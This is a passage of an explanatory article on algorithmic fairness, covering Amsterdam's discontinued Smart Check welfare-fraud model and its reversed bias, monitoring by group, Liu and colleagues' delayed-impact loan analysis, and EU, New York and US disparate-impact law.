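Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which all approved the plan, but the Participation Council did not. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that she and others wondered, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

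In March 2022 the council called for the project to end. According to the city's account, published on Openresearch.amsterdam, council members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They also objected to the lack of democratic control and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregularities. According to the council's letter, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

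The city responded by dropping age and some other variables. This addressed the objection to particular inputs, but not the objection to scoring every applicant to find a small minority. No bias test could have resolved the second objection, because a model can be equally intrusive for everybody. The elected city council had little chance to debate the question because its members learned of the project in March 2023, shortly before the pilot was due to begin.

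Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that even if the reweighing reduced bias against migrants as a whole, the model could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The widening gap for parents supports his general point, although the published results do not cover the combinations he described.

### What happened in the pilot

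In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighed model. According to city documents, the pilot started in April, but Lighthouse reports that it ran from June to August. A flag could now lead to a full investigation, but staff had to confirm it first. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model, one employee checked the flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision.

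The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed.

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training records came from people whom investigators had considered worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If the true rate among new applications was 7%, and applications that were and weren't worth investigating otherwise looked the same as in the training data, the odds fall to 1.27 × 7 ÷ 93, or about 0.10 to 1, which is a chance of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least an even chance of needing investigation,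 the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but as Lighthouse points out, the threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. Nobody has established the cause. The city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective, so the staff who judged the flags may have affected how many were counted as wrong. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test.

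The gap between women and men could also be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. A z-test gives z = 1.3, which is not significant. With rates of 22% and 18%, the relative difference would be the same, but z would be 2.0, just above the usual threshold. The city would have needed about 3,500 applicants of each sex to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap between 11% and 9%.

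Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account than the journalists. It reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the analysis of bias inconclusive, which is fair for a pilot this small. The disagreement about effectiveness is harder to settle, partly because the accounts differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications alongside the model. The city could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers, and having a separate team judge the results without knowing which had made the choice.

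### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

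No selection method could meet a standard of certainty, including selection by caseworkers, who took over again. The city's own analysis had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the withdrawal "a decision to go back to the analog process". Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated, and said her group had always thought so.

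De Zwart gave a better reason for stopping in his advice to the city. He argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. If a model does not clearly find more incorrect applications, even a moderate risk of bias is hard to defend. This argument supports withdrawing the model, but it does not justify leaving the old process unchanged.

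In a 2024 draft letter, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role in that process. As at DUO, the random checks would produce outcomes for people who had raised no suspicion.

Rotterdam also stopped using its welfare model in early 2022, according to Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*. It then abandoned an improved version because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were related to nationality or origin. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

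### Monitoring who applies, who is flagged and who appeals

A test before launch covers the applicants, staff and rules at the time, and all of these can change. Smart Check passed its test after the reweighing but failed with new applicants. An institution therefore needs to keep counting results by group while the system runs, and to decide in advance what would make it pause the system.

Monitoring should start with who is being scored. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of research, gives the example of a pool of loan applicants, which may change because of the economy or because different people choose to apply. Selection rates may not reveal such a change. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a benefit, and 600 in each group receive it. The next year, reports of intrusive investigations discourage people in the second group,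 so only 500 of them apply and 300 receive the benefit. The selection rate is still 60% in both groups, but half as many people in the second group receive the benefit as before. An auditor can detect this by comparing applicants with an estimate of everyone who is eligible. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

The institution should also count how often staff override the system, separately for each group and in each direction. Suppose a model flags 100 people in each group, and staff dismiss 40 of the flags in group A but only 20 in group B. The model may have made more mistakes about group A, or staff may have given its members the benefit of the doubt more often. To tell which, a second team can review a sample of the same files without seeing the first decision or the person's group. If staff almost never override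 the system, it may be accurate, or they may have stopped checking it. Amsterdam planned training and written instructions to keep staff checking, but only a count of overrides and a review of the files would show whether these measures worked.

Appeals can expose mistakes staff have missed, but they are a poor measure of how common the mistakes are. Suppose an agency wrongly rejects 100 people in each group. In group A, 30 of them appeal and 24 win. In group B, where fewer people can find a lawyer, 10 appeal and 8 win. The success rate is 80% in both groups, yet anyone who counted only successful appeals would think the agency had made three times as many mistakes about group A.

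The most useful information, and the most expensive to collect, is what later happens to people, including those the system did not flag. A benefits agency can investigate a small random sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many errors it misses. These errors also matter for fairness, because an unnoticed overpayment can grow into a debt. If the agency checks 200 unflagged applications from each group and finds 4 overpayments in group A and 12 in group B, members of group B may face more debt later, even if fewer of them were put through an investigation.

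### How a fairness rule can harm the group it protects

Scores may look fair on the day of a decision while the decision leaves people worse off a year later. Liu and colleagues studied this mathematically, using bank loans as their main example. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. If c₊ is the gain, c₋ the (negative) change after a default, and ρ the chance that she repays, her expected change in score is:

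expected change = c₊ × ρ + c₋ × (1 − ρ)

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then raises her expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank earns €100 from each repaid loan and loses €400 on each default, so it wants borrowers whose chance of repaying is at least 80%. The table describes 1,000 people in a disadvantaged group, starting with those most likely to repay.

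| Loans to the group | Chance of repaying for the last 200 borrowers | Average change in the group's score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 90% | +7 points |
| 400 | 70% | +8 points |
| 600 | 30% | −3 points |

A bank that cares only about profit makes 200 loans in the smaller group, and that group's average score rises by seven points. The larger group has 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 30% chance. If a regulator requires equal selection rates, the bank lends to 60% of both groups, because lending less to the larger group would cost it a lot. The extra loans in the smaller group include 200 to people, most of whom will default, and the group's average score falls, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

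Requiring equal true positive rates instead would help in this example. The bank would make 400 loans to the smaller group, and that group's average score would rise by eight points. But if the larger group had 20,000 people with the same mix of risks, the bank would make about 700 loans to the smaller group, whose average score would fall by eight points. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise or lower a group's average score, depending on the groups. They also show that equal true positive rates can give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than it would get from a bank with no fairness rule.

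In this model, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. This result assumes that lenders are more cautious than borrowers need them to be, as in the example, and that the bank judges people correctly. If the last 200 borrowers had an 80% chance of repaying but the bank believed it was 30%, equal selection rates would raise the group's average score by 12 points. Fairness rules are therefore more likely to help when an institution underestimates a group, which is often why people ask for them.

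Liu and colleagues tested their theory on American credit scores from 2003 and reported results in line with it. But they simulated how the scores would change rather than following real borrowers, and they looked only one step ahead. They also assumed that being refused a loan does not itself change a person's score. Someone who loses her job because she cannot borrow money to repair her car may be much worse off, so the model can understate the harm of a refusal. The study is a good reason to follow what happens to the people fairness rules are meant to help, but it does not show that such rules usually backfire.

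If an institution can predict these effects well, it can aim for them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's improvement while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example, this would mean making 400 loans. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user chooses. Any such method needs reliable data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, which many institutions do not collect.

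### Duties under European and New York law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for bias, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after release. Institutions that use them must monitor them too, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A city that starts developing a welfare model now should plan for them, since it will probably still be using the model in December 2027.

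It is not always obvious how to classify a system. The Dutch algorithm register lists Rotterdam's old welfare model as a high-risk AI system but Smart Check only as an "impactful algorithm", although both selected people for investigation.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

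Compliance seems to be low. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

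### The American dispute over disparate impact

Under disparate-impact liability, an institution can break the law through a practice that disproportionately harms a group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order does not repeal the laws Congress passed, so workers can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws.

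Opponents share the Justice Department's concern that this liability pushes employers to choose people by race. The employers who aim for a ratio just above 80% are some evidence for that concern. Opponents also argue that groups can have different results for reasons unrelated to the employer.

Fourteen state attorneys general, including Massachusetts's, defend disparate-impact liability in their September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They stress that this liability applies only to unjustified effects, so an employer may keep a test that the job requires. They add that looking at results can reveal disguised intentional discrimination, and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress.

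For prediction systems, the supporters have the stronger practical argument. A model has no intentions, and its developers may not know that an input acts as a proxy for race, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would rarely apply. The opponents' concern is still a good reason to choose repairs carefully. Using a more accurate target or dropping an irrelevant input can reduce a disparity without treating any applicant differently because of race.

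*Mobley v. Workday*, a private lawsuit in California, tests how this liability applies to a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, claims that Workday's screening tools helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, reasoning that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. To prove that they do, the applicants need evidence comparing the tools' results for older and younger people, so a vendor's records of those results matter in court as well as in an audit.
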